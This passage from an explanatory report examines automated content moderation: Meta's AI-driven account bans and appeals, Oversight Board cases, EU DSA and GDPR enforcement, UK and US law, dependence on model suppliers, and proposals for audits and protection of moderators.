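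Meta had said in March only that people would continue to play a key role in critical decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts, which doesn't guarantee that a person reads each appeal. Ault got a reply to her appeal within minutes. A person could still have read it, because moderators often decide in seconds, but she couldn't find out. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes the same problem more generally and says that often the only way to appeal is through more AI.

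The DSA doesn't protect people in Canada, and the people it covers report little success in using it. Repro Uncensored, which monitors takedowns, documented more than 700 reports from across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. Its founder, Martha Dimitratou, told Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, that account holders had largely failed to get redress under the DSA. The true success rate may be higher, because people who got their accounts back quickly have less reason to contact such a group.

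Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in October, in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, that many of the bans came without a clear reason and hit queer and progressive accounts, which led critics to accuse Meta of censorship. Without clear reasons, neither the critics nor Meta can easily show whether a ban was politically motivated, caused by a software error, or correct.

An explanation can also be wrong. *Instagram nahm das No-Kings-Konto vom Netz* (Dobler, 2026) reports that Meta changed its explanation for the No Kings ban within days and ended up blaming a tool based on Anthropic's Claude. An ordinary user who had received only the first explanation would have appealed on the wrong grounds. Getting an account back can also take longer than it appears. *Unrühmliche Unternehmensgeschichte* (Ballweber, 2026) reports that the No Kings administrators were still locked out after the account had become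 visible again.

### The Oversight Board's cases

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, but its wider recommendations are not binding. Meta says it has committed to implement, or to explore whether it can implement, 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, though exploring a recommendation could mean doing nothing.

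The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was its first decision on a disabled account. The account, which had more than 70,000 followers, had repeatedly threatened a female journalist. In June the Board upheld the ban but raised concerns about due process. LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process* reports that the Board wanted Meta to give users a dashboard of their violations, penalties and appeals, and to disclose when AI is involved in a decision. The Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* mentions a "constant drumbeat" of users who see no reason for their bans.

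On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board took a second case, about an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and a picture of Romanian fascist leaders. Two users had reported the account, a human reviewer found a violation, and the account holder never appealed. The Board will consider whether a name or profile picture alone can justify a ban (*Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

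Meta itself referred both cases to the Board. Neither concerns a mistaken ban by software, the problem people like Ault complain about, so the Board will learn little about that problem until it accepts an appeal from one of them.

### Enforcement in 2026

The European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta had made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. Meta avoided a possible fine by offering changes, which became legally binding on 30 November 2026. According to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the company has four months to make them.

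According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and to choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will also drop messages suggesting that users consult a lawyer first. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files. The newspaper could then explain that the picture was news and attach the published article, and the reporter could explain why a comment about her mother was frightening. These explanations could make a real difference to a model or reviewer that lacked context.

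But the changes don't make clear who reads the files. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain this and the role of automation, and wants the Commission to push for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission told netzpolitik.org, the German news site where Ströbele Romero writes, that closing this part of the case does not mean Meta complies with every rule on reporting. The Commission has no other open case on Meta's moderation or complaint routes.

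Three days later the Commission issued another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists better training and resources for human reviewers among possible remedies. Meta has assigned much of its work on scams to AI, so the finding suggests that a regulator may treat too little human review as a failure to control risk. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

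### Data protection law, Britain and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The regulation protects people rather than companies, so the newspaper can't rely on it, but a freelance photographer whose clients all reach her through a banned account might be able to.

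In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied the rule to X, formerly Twitter. X's software had wrongly linked a post by a Dutch user, Danny Mekić, to child sexual exploitation, and X had made his account harder to find. Removing a single post would probably not be significant enough for the rule to apply.

Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, allowing more automated decisions as long as people can get human review. Its Online Safety Act (2023) requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to run a complaints procedure. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but it doesn't settle individual disputes. Unlike EU law, the Act doesn't provide for certified dispute bodies or ban solely automated decisions on complaints.

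Users in the United States have fewer rights. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and over what the platforms remove in good faith. The First Amendment also restricts what the government can demand of platforms, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's choice of which posts to show is a form of protected speech. The newspaper would therefore have to rely on whatever appeal the platform offered. Public Knowledge's *Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation* (2025) describes the first few Supreme Court cases on the government's role in moderation.

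The reporter would be in much the same position. Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* urged platforms, which had laid off thousands of safety staff, to respond to growing threats against public officials before the 2026 elections. A platform that ignored these recommendations would generally break no federal law.

Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. It gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal and protects platforms that remove too much in good faith. EFF warns lawmakers against rules that effectively force platforms to automate. A 48-hour limit could do that to platforms that receive many requests, although victims have good reason to want a short deadline.

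### Whether models make decisions easier to check

Companies argue that automation can improve accountability. A model applies a written policy more consistently than thousands of moderators do, and software can record a reason for every decision, which a moderator with 20 seconds per video cannot do. David Sullivan, head of the industry group Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, told the 2025 panel that generative AI could explain decisions better and give users more context. Wisniak sees similar possibilities, such as a model pointing to the exact moment in an hour-long video that broke a rule, so that the user could cut it or write a better appeal.

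This is a good argument, but it depends on what the company records. The reason a model writes may not be what caused its decision, so a file of such reasons is weak evidence. A more useful record would contain the post, the exact policy text, the model version, the output, the threshold and whether a person reviewed the decision. An auditor could then rerun the decision on the market photograph with a different caption or account name to find out what affected the result. An auditor can't rerun a human moderator's past decision, or a model's if the supplier has withdrawn that version.

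Consistency helps only if someone finds and fixes the errors a model repeats. Wisniak therefore accepts using models to sort appeals but not to decide them, and warns of a loop in which one automated decision confirms another. Using a different supplier's model for appeals would reduce this risk but not remove it.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Most platforms use ready-made models instead of building their own, according to Wisniak. If a supplier's model wrongly associates Palestinian posts with terrorism, every platform using that model may inherit the error unless the platform retrains it. The ECNL study reviewed more than 200 academic papers and interviewed company staff, but it did not measure how often platforms inherit the same errors. Suppliers' models disagree on hate speech, which suggests that the effect would be strongest if one supplier dominated the market. Meta, which has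 its own model, is less exposed than a small forum.

Wisniak advises platforms to negotiate performance standards, audit rights and clear liability for harm, to use several models, and to keep enough moderators to take over if a model fails. A large platform may get such terms, but a forum that spends a few hundred dollars a month probably won't, and may do better to run an open-weight model itself.

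Regulation does little to help. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give their business customers technical documentation, but it doesn't list content moderation as a high-risk use, which would carry stricter duties.

### Proposals for oversight

In July 2026, EFF made eight recommendations, which include regular audits for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, and holding outside vendors to the same standards. EFF wants people to decide all appeals promptly, and automation to help moderators rather than replace them. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards from civil society groups, under which companies should automate decisions only with "sufficiently high confidence" in their quality. The principles set no numerical threshold, so in practice each company decides what is high enough.

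ECNL wants governments to make human oversight and human rights impact assessments compulsory. Both organisations' proposals would have people view more posts than they would under full automation. EFF itself names relief for moderators as the main benefit of automation. In the earlier example of a million posts, human appeals raised the number of harmful posts people viewed by about a sixth. The extra viewing may be justified because it corrects mistakes, but someone has to do it, and the proposals would be stronger if they limited how much of it any one person does.

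Outside testing would be harder to arrange. Platforms have often refused to give details of their automated systems or made misleading statements about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit, and approved researchers can apply for internal data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. But researchers have no right to run their own test posts through a platform's moderation system.

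A regulator could build a secret test set to check platforms' models. Measuring recall (the share of violations a model catches) with reasonable precision takes about 340 violating posts per language, so testing one rule in all 24 official EU languages would take around 8,200, plus many harmless posts. People would have to label the posts, but the regulator could reuse the set for every platform and every new model, replacing some posts as language changes. It would have to keep the set out of training data. Testing hash matching and police work on CSAM would need a separate arrangement with the few bodies that can legally hold the files.

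These rules barely cover workers. A very large platform has to report how many moderators it has for Dutch and describe their training and support, but not how many graphic videos each one saw a day or how many became ill or resigned. It also doesn't have to count the labellers who prepared the model's training data. Workplace safety law obliges employers to protect their own staff, so the duty to protect contracted moderators falls mainly on the contractor. EU lawmakers could add hours of graphic viewing, days of exposure per person and sick leave to the staffing report, and include contractors' staff. Much of the exposure data should already exist, because companies that time each decision to the second have logs of what their moderators open.
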